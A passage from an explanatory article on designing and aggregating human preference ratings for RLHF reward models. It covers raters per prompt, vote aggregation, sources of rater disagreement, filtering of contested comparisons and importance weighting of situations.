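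If preparing prompts costs nothing, one rating on each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The standard error rises to 2.2 points with three raters on each of 333 prompts, and to 3.5 points with ten raters on each of 100 prompts.

### When the same few people judge everything

The formula assumes that every rating comes from a fresh person, but in most tests a limited group judges many prompts each. Some of them will lean towards one of the models throughout, perhaps because they like its tone. Let s_person² be the variance of these personal leanings and R the number of different people in the test. If they share the work equally, the variance becomes

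s_item²/N + s_person²/R + s_rater²/(NK)

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the middle term. If raters' personal leanings have a standard deviation of 6 points and the same three people judge everything, an error of about 3.5 points remains even with a million prompts. If 30 people each judge a thirtieth of the prompts, the error falls to 1.1 points. This requires more raters in total, but only one per prompt.

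*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three people rated the emojis that language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between the models explained 0.7% of the variation in scores, while differences between the raters explained 22.1%. One model ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on which rater the researchers left out. They calculated that an acceptably reliable ranking would take 27 raters with 290 sentences, and that with three raters even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. The models were so similar that almost any source of error could reorder them, so a test of models that differ more would need fewer raters.

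The same limit applies to AI judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding test items "futile" against a judge's preference for particular systems, which only additional judges can average out. Running one judge many times does not help much either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variation, and that repeated runs contributed much less. It recommends a small pilot in which several judges assess the same items. The developer can then put the variances estimated from the pilot into a formula like the one above to compare designs before paying for the full test. This works with human raters too, and psychologists have long planned tests that way.

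### Why studies recommend different numbers

Published recommendations range from one rater per item to more than a hundred. The case for one rater comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. Three translators rated each document, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice, in both language pairs.

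Riley and colleagues also found that giving all the translations of a document to the same person made rankings much more stable, and for German roughly doubled the measure of stability. Side-by-side comparisons already have this advantage, because one rater sees both responses. Sharing the work equally among raters helped for German, but for Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few people did most of it. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce differences between raters. They caution that their raters were experts, that they had at most three ratings to draw on, and that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

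Studies of offensive language and chatbot safety, where people disagree more, point towards larger panels. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to existing ratings and used them to simulate tests of any size. Model A gave answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B's answers were slightly distorted, so a good test should detect that A is better. When the measure was the average gap between a model's mean answer and the human mean, a fixed budget worked better with more raters per item, up to about 100. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the difference took at least 25 raters per item. When the measure was the number of items on which A came closer than B to the human answers, more items and fewer raters per item worked better.

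*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical answers, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each dataset and measure, the researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings that gave a p-value of at most 0.05, meaning that equally good models would show a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The table shows the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value with that total.

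| Dataset | Matching the most common answer | Matching the full spread of answers | Counting item-by-item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 | 120 | 1 |
| Chatbot safety | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2 | 140 | 60 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 100 | 240 | 80 |

The number of raters needed depends more on the measure than on the dataset, and a measure of spread needs many. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic. Model A answers "toxic" 60% of the time, matching human opinion exactly, and model B does so 80% of the time. With one rating and one model answer per comment, A disagrees with the rater 48% of the time and B only 44% of the time. B looks better, and adding more comments of the same kind would only make this wrong result look more certain. Many ratings and many model answers per comment would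 show that A's share of "toxic" answers matches the human share and B's is 20 points too high.

Counting wins is less sensitive to noise within an item. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins, and it still wins if new ratings move its error to 0.11. Homan and colleagues explain that extra ratings therefore change few individual results, while each additional item adds a new one. But extra ratings do matter when the two errors are close, and in three of the five rows of the table, the best number of ratings per item for counting wins was 20 or more.

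In a preference test, the number of raters per prompt can also change the win rate, depending on how wins are counted. Suppose 60% of people prefer the new model's response on every prompt. The expected share of individual votes for the new model is 60% however many people vote. But if the developer counts the prompts that the new model wins by majority, the expected result is 60% with one rater, 65% with three, and close to 100% with a very large panel. A developer who moves from one rater to three and reports majority wins could mistake the increase for an improvement in the model.

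Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use the simulations to advise practitioners to add items when measuring agreement with the majority, and often to use more than ten raters per item when capturing the range of opinion. They also say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a developer divides them well between items and raters. But the largest panels in the table should not be taken literally. With 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per comment leaves about eight comments, and in the most extreme case, 250 ratings with 240 raters leaves a single tweet. This works in a simulation that draws every item from one known distribution, but a real test of eight prompts would miss most of the situations in which people use a model.

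The results also depend on the statistic. When the goal was the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number for the full spread of answers fell to between one and eight on every real dataset. K in these simulations also sets both the number of answers from each model and the number of human ratings, so some of the benefit of a larger K comes from sampling the models more often, which a developer could do without hiring more raters.

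Both sets of simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real ratings in ways that kept track of who gave them. For 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, this increased the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 when the measure was the average gap between the model's answers and people's. For toxic comments, which small groups had rated in batches of 20, the best number rose from 9 to 20. Some measures required five times as many ratings in total. For example, when the measure was matching the most common answer on the toxic comments, the total rose from 500 to 2,500, though the best design still had one rater per comment.

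This is to be expected if personal leanings add an error that only more raters can reduce. The exact numbers are less certain. The researchers tested no panel larger than 100, so the best panel size for the conversations could be even larger. Each toxic comment had only five real ratings, so a simulated panel of 20 counts the same few people several times. When the difference between the two models was smaller, the best panel size for the toxic comments rose only from 8 to 10.

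For an ordinary preference test, which measures a new model's average share of votes, the evidence favours using one rater per prompt and a large, rotating pool of raters. To find out how opinion divides on particular prompts, such as whether a sizeable minority finds a response offensive, a developer needs many raters for each prompt.

### Extra raters for uncertain comparisons

The number of raters can vary between comparisons. One simple rule is to ask two people and add a third only if they disagree. This gives the same majority label as always asking three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If raters agree 72% of the time, as OpenAI's did, the rule takes an average of 2.28 ratings per comparison instead of 3. Single labels are still better for training when new comparisons are free. But at the gain OpenAI observed, the rule breaks even with single labels when preparing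 a comparison costs as much as about 1.5 ratings, compared with about 3 if three people rate every comparison.

More elaborate designs estimate the value of each additional rating. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) describes a rule that assigns the next rater to the item with the largest expected gain in predictive accuracy, estimated from separate data. This is the best policy if gains shrink on average as an item receives more raters, though estimates from a limited sample don't always follow that pattern. The paper also compares two fixed designs, one that spreads raters evenly and one that puts three raters on some items and none on the rest. The even spread had lower prediction error in all 15 cases, and the difference was significant in 14. Concentrating raters on a few items wastes ratings unless there is a good reason to choose those items.

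A related idea is to choose which responses people compare. Liu and colleagues note that preference collection often uses such adaptive methods. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden scores and paired those that looked most evenly matched. The standard approach, which pairs items at random and fits a Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than their method did with fewer than 2,500. However, their method requires raters to work in rounds, because each round of pairings depends on earlier results. The simulation also placed all the items on a single scale, whereas in RLHF people compare only responses to the same prompt, and each prompt usually has just a few.

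*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated control tasks to test several methods that pick the comparisons the reward model is most uncertain about. This often helped when the labels were artificial and error-free, but with labels from real crowd workers, no method did better than its own version with randomly chosen comparisons. The researchers suspect that the workers had different preferences from one another, which the models could not represent.

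Adaptive designs need particular care in tests. If contested prompts have five ratings and easy ones have one, an average over all ratings counts each contested prompt five times. Averaging within each prompt first fixes this, but the stopping rule can also introduce bias. If a third rater is added only when the first two disagree, a response that 60% of people prefer would get an average vote share of 61.6%. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes a similar problem when the allocation differs between models, since a model tested mostly on difficult items will look worse than one tested on the full set.

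Uncertainty also doesn't always show where another rater would help. The first two raters may have disagreed because one of them missed a factual error, in which case a third can settle it. But if the responses are equally good, or if people want different things from them, the vote will stay close to even however many raters the developer adds. A developer who always assigns the next rater to the most evenly split comparison would keep paying for more votes on comparisons like these.

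## Combining judgments when raters disagree

MultiPref includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Suppose five people compare them and three prefer the long response. The developer has to turn this 3–2 vote into a term in the loss, and each way of doing so rests on a different assumption about why they disagreed.

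### Majority vote and vote shares

If three of five raters prefer the longer response, the usual method, majority vote, labels it "chosen" and discards the count, so the comparison enters the loss exactly as it would after a 5–0 vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that training widens the gap between the two responses' scores with full confidence in both cases. Treating the two votes alike is reasonable if one response really is better and the two dissenters made a mistake.

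Training on the vote share keeps the count. If z is the long response's score minus the short one's, the loss for this comparison becomes

Loss = −0.6 log σ(z) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(z))

This is lowest when σ(z) is 0.6, which requires a gap of 0.41. Entering the five votes as five separate comparisons, each with a weight of one fifth, gives the same result. The method assumes that the votes split the way people in general would. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the full distribution of labels is a better training target than any one person's vote, and that using it leads to better calibrated predictions and less overfitting.

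Five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer a response. If people in general were split exactly in half, a panel of five would still split 3–2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning also magnifies small gaps in reward. With β at 0.1, if the model starts out equally likely to give either response, a gap of 0.41 makes it about 58 times as likely to give the higher-reward one.

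### Estimating each rater's reliability

Some of the five raters may be more careful than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together. Huang and colleagues apply it to preference data, where a rater can choose either response or call a tie:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every comparison, such as the majority vote.
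2. Build an error table for each rater. It records how often the rater chose A, B or a tie when the answer was A, and likewise when the answer was B or a tie.
3. Use the tables to calculate, for each comparison, how probable each answer is given the votes.
4. Rebuild the tables with these probabilities as weights, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Leave ties aside, and suppose that the three people who chose the long response are right 60% of the time and the other two are right 90% of the time. If neither response had an advantage beforehand, the odds that the long one is better are

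(0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)² = 0.042

which is a probability of 4%. The method therefore overrules the majority and picks the short response. If all five were right 70% of the time, it would side with the majority and give the long response a 70% chance of being better.

Huang and colleagues also give less weight to contested comparisons. A comparison's weight is one half when the votes, adjusted for reliability, are evenly divided, and rises towards one as the votes become unanimous.

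The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes on each item and found that Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no simulated raters were deliberately misleading. But every simulated item had a true label, which a preference comparison may lack. Huang and colleagues write that their "latent true preference" is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer, yet the calculation treats it as one. As with Khetan and colleagues' method, a rater whose tastes differ from the majority's will look inaccurate and lose influence.

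The model also has no term for how difficult a comparison is. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating everything together protects raters who get many ambiguous comparisons, but it does so only partly. When the estimates don't clearly favour either response, the method counts any vote as about half right and half wrong, which pulls a good rater's estimated accuracy towards 50%.

### What raters disagree about

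*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual judgments in two datasets to find out why raters disagreed. One, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses. The other comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), for which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues used the individual scores for about 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out, and treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference.

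"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" classifies a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

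The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a pair. The table shows the most common causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
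| A request with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, so many of the percentages are uncertain by about ten points, and the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements (kappa was just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreement between raters seems to come from differences in what they wanted. The researchers give the necklace pair as one example of a disagreement about length.

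Zhang and colleagues then trained standard reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. One model, trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, scored the responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. For Bradley-Terry models, using the size of the gap to tell contested pairs from the rest worked slightly worse than chance.

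Training on every individual vote, which amounts to training on vote shares, did not fix this. It made the Bradley-Terry model less confident in general but no better at recognising contested pairs. For MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed, the model's average confidence in the winner fell from 79% to 67%. Training on a vote share of 60% helps a reward model with new comparisons only if the model can find something in the text that predicts disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar result for Arabic comments that people had checked for sexism. Models trained on vote shares were only slightly better than a simple word-based model at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

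### Predicting a spread of preferences

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out. A gap of 0.41 could mean that everyone finds the two necklace answers about equally good, or that people hold strong and opposing views. Some reward models therefore predict a mean score μ and a standard deviation s for each response, on the assumption that people differ in how much they value it. The chance that someone prefers A is then

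P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To match a 60% vote share, the fraction in brackets has to be about 0.25. A mean gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4 achieves this, but so does a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Fang and colleagues prove that simple choices between responses cannot determine which is right.

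Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the strength of each preference. They treat a difference of less than 0.5 between a person's two scores as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These cutoffs fix the scale. On MultiPref, their model predicted raters' choices as well as Bradley-Terry did, with 66% accuracy. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it was better at identifying the contested one but still far from reliable, ranking it as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for Bradley-Terry.

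Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels to each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean score lies at the high bar and the standard deviation equals the distance between the bars. They report that their model outperformed other reward models on four datasets. But they took the labels from existing reward models and AI judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how those models behave rather than how people differ.

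Developers can also use such models to find test questions on which people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues applied one to WildBench, a benchmark graded by an AI judge, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and each time the AI judge preferred the response that complied. A model that refuses whenever a sizeable minority would want it to refuse would lose points on all 21.

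### Discarding contested comparisons

Another option is to leave out contested comparisons, on the assumption that they are too unreliable to learn from. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had NVIDIA's raters also compare the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero. They kept the three most similar ratings for each comparison and discarded the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. A comparison rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be discarded because the three closest ratings span four points. For the remaining comparisons, the researchers averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. They left a comparison out of training if the result was zero, as it would be for ratings of −1, −1 and 1.

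A 3–2 split can pass both tests. Suppose three people rate the long necklace answer slightly better (−1) and two rate the short one much better (3). The three most similar ratings are all −1, so the filtered data show a unanimous slight preference for the long answer, even though the average of all five ratings is 0.6, on the short answer's side of zero. No comparison with five ratings can fail the first test, because at least three must fall on the same side of zero, and ratings on one side never span more than two points.

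This kind of filtering raises agreement statistics whether or not it improves the labels. If someone tosses five coins and keeps the three that match best, those three will always show the same side. The table shows weighted kappa at each stage for NVIDIA's datasets.

| Dataset and task | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness of a single response | Initial collection | 0.465 |
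| | After quality control, with the three closest ratings | 0.706 |
| | After dropping responses with wide disagreement | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, choice between two responses | Raw ratings | 0.489 |
| | With the three closest ratings, after dropping wide disagreement | 0.843 |
| | After dropping averages that round to zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, choice between two responses | After outlier and disagreement filtering | 0.890 |

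The HelpSteer2 figures of 0.791 for single responses and 0.878 for preferences come from different tasks and scales, so they don't show that people agree more about preferences. The selection of ratings only partly explains the first rise in the HelpSteer2 figures, because NVIDIA and its vendor also clarified the guidelines, had at least two people review each annotation and removed raters they did not trust. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations.

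For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report kappas from 0.857 for multilingual comparisons to 0.897 for code. They attribute this agreement partly to strict recruitment and partly to filtering, but the final figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Whether filtering improves training

The main studies seem to contradict one another on whether data with a higher kappa trains a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the Reddit comparisons generally made their reward model less accurate. They still filtered the labels they used to choose between reward models, keeping only those confident enough that they expected 80% of them to match the researchers' own choices.

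Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reused the Reddit comparisons that more than one person had judged. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement, and one chosen at random. On 1,267 other comparisons, the reward model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. In one low-agreement comparison, raters had split 11 to 11 between the two summaries, so any single label for it would be close to random.

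Gooding and Mansoor attribute the result to the difference in quality between the two summaries being compared. People tend to agree when one summary is obviously better, so a set with only high agreement contains mostly easy comparisons, and a reward model may learn superficial features from them. Gooding and Mansoor also checked the reward models against experts' ratings of news summaries. Training on the balanced set gave higher rank correlations than training on the high-agreement set for coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51), but a lower one for factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The random set, which had a similar mix of agreement levels to the balanced one, also did well. The study is therefore better evidence against keeping only high-agreement comparisons than for constructing a set with a particular range of agreement.

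By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its reward model kept improving with more curated pairs, but not with the 12 million uncurated ones. In a separate test of one round of curation, letting AI models select the data raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The gain was 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they also had guidelines for each comparison, search engines and other tools. The team also took pairs whose labels had failed curation and swapped "chosen" and "rejected". Adding these pairs improved the model further.

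The studies removed different kinds of data. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI removed labels from unsure or unreliable raters, and Gooding and Mansoor's high-agreement set left out contested comparisons. Many of the comparisons excluded from these two datasets were probably difficult but correctly labelled. The Skywork team was looking for wrong labels. Its pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and AI models had labelled many of them, while OpenAI's labels came from trained raters under close supervision. OpenAI also had only about 65,000 comparisons, so losing one mattered more than it would have in a collection of 40 million.

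The rough measure of information from the previous section, N(2p − 1)², shows how much label accuracy matters. If the labels in half of a dataset are right 80% of the time, adding the other half at equal weight helps as long as its labels are right more than about 62% of the time. Even the weakest raters on the hardest Reddit comparisons agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time, so by this calculation their labels are worth keeping. Labels that are right less than half the time do harm, but flipping them makes them useful, since 30% accuracy becomes 70%. This would explain both OpenAI's result and Skywork's, although neither team tested it directly.

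Developers can also give weak preferences less weight instead of removing them. NVIDIA multiplied each comparison's loss by the average strength of the preference, on a scale from 1 to 3, which raised a reward model's benchmark score from 91.5 to 92.7. NVIDIA had already filtered the comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether weighting could replace filtering.

### Minority views and mistakes

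Critics often object that majority labels erase minority views. Larger panels magnify a majority in training labels just as they do in win rates. If 40% of people prefer short answers, the majority labels from a very large panel will almost never favour the shorter answer. Dawid-Skene can reduce the minority's influence further.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for evidence that such disagreement is more than carelessness. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that led to their choice. In 42.6% of the test posts on which raters disagreed, they were split only between hateful and offensive. When two raters disagreed on one of these posts, the words they marked overlapped by more than half in 58.2% of cases. It seems they had usually noticed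 the same thing but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive.

Changing the training labels did not improve accuracy on disputed posts. Models trained on majority labels and on vote shares were both right about 58% of the time, and a model with a separate output for each rater was right 55% of the time. When this last model misclassified posts at the hateful/offensive boundary, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it requires a single correct label for each post. The study did not test RLHF, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the connection to reward models as a hypothesis.

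The reply to the objection is that some disagreement is error. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset with the choices of eight leading reward models. All eight contradicted the label in 7% of comparisons. Three people then rejudged a sample of these comparisons. Where most of them also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. In one such case, a user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, but the original rater preferred the response that suggested board games again.

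Yeh and colleagues also examined comparisons where their own three annotators disagreed with one another. They attributed only 2% of these cases to mislabelling, and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found. Attentive raters seem to disagree mostly because they want different things, while a single label that both the reward models and new raters reject is more likely to be a mistake.

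Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset by flipping labels that all eight reward models contradicted, keeping comparisons where the disagreement looked subjective, and removing the part of the harmlessness data where both responses were often bad. An AI judge rated a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. This is weak evidence that the cleaning helped, because the figure includes ties and the judge may share biases with the reward models used for the cleaning.

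To tell mistakes from differences in taste, developers can store each person's vote as well as the final label and ask for a short reason, as NVIDIA did. Yeh and colleagues also recommend offering a "both are bad" option and rechecking labels that every reward model contradicts. If the two people who preferred the short necklace answer thought the long one contained a false claim, the developer should check the claim and correct the label if they were right. If they only wanted less to read, neither side made a mistake, and the developer has to decide whether the model should follow the majority, ask users how much detail they want, or give extra weight to people whom the majority's choice serves badly.

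## Weighting comparisons by how often a situation occurs

Once a developer has a label for the necklace comparison, it enters the loss alongside thousands of others about code, recipes or tax forms. Without explicit weights, each situation counts in proportion to its share of the data. If L_s is the average loss on comparisons from situation s, and q_s is that situation's share, then

Average loss = Σ q_s L_s

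These shares make up the prompt distribution. Reinforcement learning has its own prompt distribution, and Liu and colleagues describe the goal of this stage as maximizing the average reward over those prompts. They can differ from the prompts used to train the reward model. Because this stage needs no human labels, a developer can change its mix of prompts cheaply, but extra practice on rare prompts helps only if the reward model scores the responses accurately.

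### Where the shares come from

Ouyang and colleagues took InstructGPT's customer prompts from OpenAI's test interface and left out requests from customers' finished products. An extraction request that a product sent a million times a day would be missing unless someone had also tried it by hand in the test interface. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and kept at most 200 prompts per user.

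Such a cap can change the shares a lot. Suppose one customer submits 5,000 legal prompts and 100 others submit 20 prompts each on other subjects. Legal prompts are 71% of the total before the cap and 9% after it. Removing duplicates can also reduce the share of repetitive work, in which one long instruction precedes many different texts, so the 1.9% share for extraction may understate how much customers used the model for it. Both steps are sensible because they stop one customer from dominating the data and save raters from judging near-copies, but the resulting shares no longer measure the volume of use.

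OpenAI got some idea of how much the mix of tasks matters by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Public collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' prompts. Raters preferred the FLAN model to one fine-tuned on OpenAI's own example answers 30% of the time, and the T0 model 27% of the time. The answers in the three datasets probably also differed in quality, so the mix of tasks may explain only part of the gap.

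*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes more specific rules that Meta uses to select prompts for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta discards prompts that are very close in meaning to others, then samples the rest to match either real traffic or preset targets. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is. At least 10% of the samples must be opening turns, because these shape users' first impressions.

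The number of responses per prompt would affect the weights too, but OpenAI corrected for it by dividing by the number of pairs. The pairs in a ranking overlap heavily: if a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows without a new judgment. Ouyang and colleagues therefore processed all of a prompt's pairs together, with this loss:

Loss for a prompt = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] Σ log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) )

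If every prompt counts equally, each pair has a weight of 1/36 in a ranking of nine responses and 1/6 in a ranking of four. The reward model trained this way predicted new comparisons better than one trained on shuffled pairs, and training took less computing because the model processed each response only once. Counting prompts equally makes sense when the goal is to match how often situations occur in use, but it discards some precision because a ranking of nine can hold about four times as much information as a ranking of four (18.5 bits against 4.6).

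### Importance weights and effective sample size

A developer who knows what share p_s each situation ought to have can correct the data. The intended average loss is Σ p_s L_s, and multiplying and dividing each term by q_s gives

Σ p_s L_s = Σ q_s (p_s / q_s) L_s

So each comparison from situation s needs an importance weight of p_s / q_s. This works only if the dataset contains some comparisons from every situation, and if those comparisons are typical of that situation.

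Suppose half of a developer's comparisons come from routine situations and half from rare ones that make up 1% of use. Each routine comparison gets a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and each rare one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02.

Unequal weights cost precision. If N independent measurements each have variance v, their weighted average has variance v × Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of n measurements has variance v/n. The two are equal when

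n = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the effective sample size. In the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to 19,604, so the effective sample size is about 5,100. The developer has paid for 10,000 comparisons and gets the precision of roughly half as many, because the rare ones hardly count. They still have a use, since the developer can measure performance in rare situations separately with 5,000 comparisons instead of the 100 that a random sample would have contained.

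Weighting in the other direction reduces the effective sample size far more. If comparisons are collected in proportion to use, with 9,900 routine and 100 rare, and the developer wants both kinds to count equally, each rare comparison needs a weight of 50 and each routine one a weight of 0.505. The effective sample size falls to 396, and half of the result depends on 100 comparisons. Capping the rare weight at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 2,900 but give rare situations only 17% of the influence. These figures apply strictly to averages and are only a rough guide for training, because a reward model can apply what it learns in one situation to another.

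### Reweighting, resampling or collecting more

A developer can also draw comparisons for training in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying the loss. The two methods have the same average effect, but in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) found that resampling works better when a model learns from small random batches, as neural networks do. With reweighting, a comparison with a weight of 50 causes an occasional very large update, while resampling spreads the same influence over many ordinary updates. Their experiments covered regression, classification and a reinforcement learning problem, but not preference data.

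Resampling causes problems when there are few rare comparisons. To make 100 rare comparisons fill half of a 10,000-comparison dataset, the developer has to repeat each one 50 times, and OpenAI found that repeating data made its reward model overfit. The developer could drop routine comparisons instead, but an even split would leave only 200 comparisons in total, about half the effective sample size that weighting gives.

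Collecting more rare comparisons avoids both problems. To get another 4,900 by sampling at random, a developer would have to label 490,000 comparisons, which would cost $637,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each. If a classifier can first pick out the rare prompts from usage logs, the labels would cost about $6,400. But the classifier will miss rare prompts that don't resemble the ones it was trained on, so the new data may cover only the more obvious cases.

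Using targeted data can help much more than using more data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets and tested them on chat, reasoning and safety. A different dataset gave the best results on each, and adding more data often did not help. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, the strongest dataset on safety, gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

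### Whether the weights last

Importance weights can lose their effect in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many photographs a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect on that number. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also faded on the same kind of task.

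Weights matter when a model has to make errors somewhere, because they influence where. A network large enough to fit every label faces no such trade-off. The shape of the loss also plays a part. When the gap z between two scores is large, −log σ(z) is close to e^(−z), and

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

A weight of 50 has about the same effect as narrowing the gap by log 50, or 3.9. That is a large change when gaps are around 5, but negligible once they have grown to 500. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that when a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, weights affect how fast it learns but not the boundary it ends up with. When the data can't be separated this way, the weights still change the final result.

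Reward models use this same loss. Training on vote shares would not necessarily preserve the effect of the weights, because a model flexible enough to match each comparison's vote share separately still doesn't have to fit one comparison less well to fit another better.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. When they replaced the loss function's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, like 1/z, the weights kept their effect. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and weights. This remedy has drawbacks for preference data. In their theory, the best weight was the cube of the usual one, so a 10-to-1 imbalance called for a weight of around 1,000, which is no longer a simple ratio of shares. A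 gap in scores could also no longer be interpreted as a probability of preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty.

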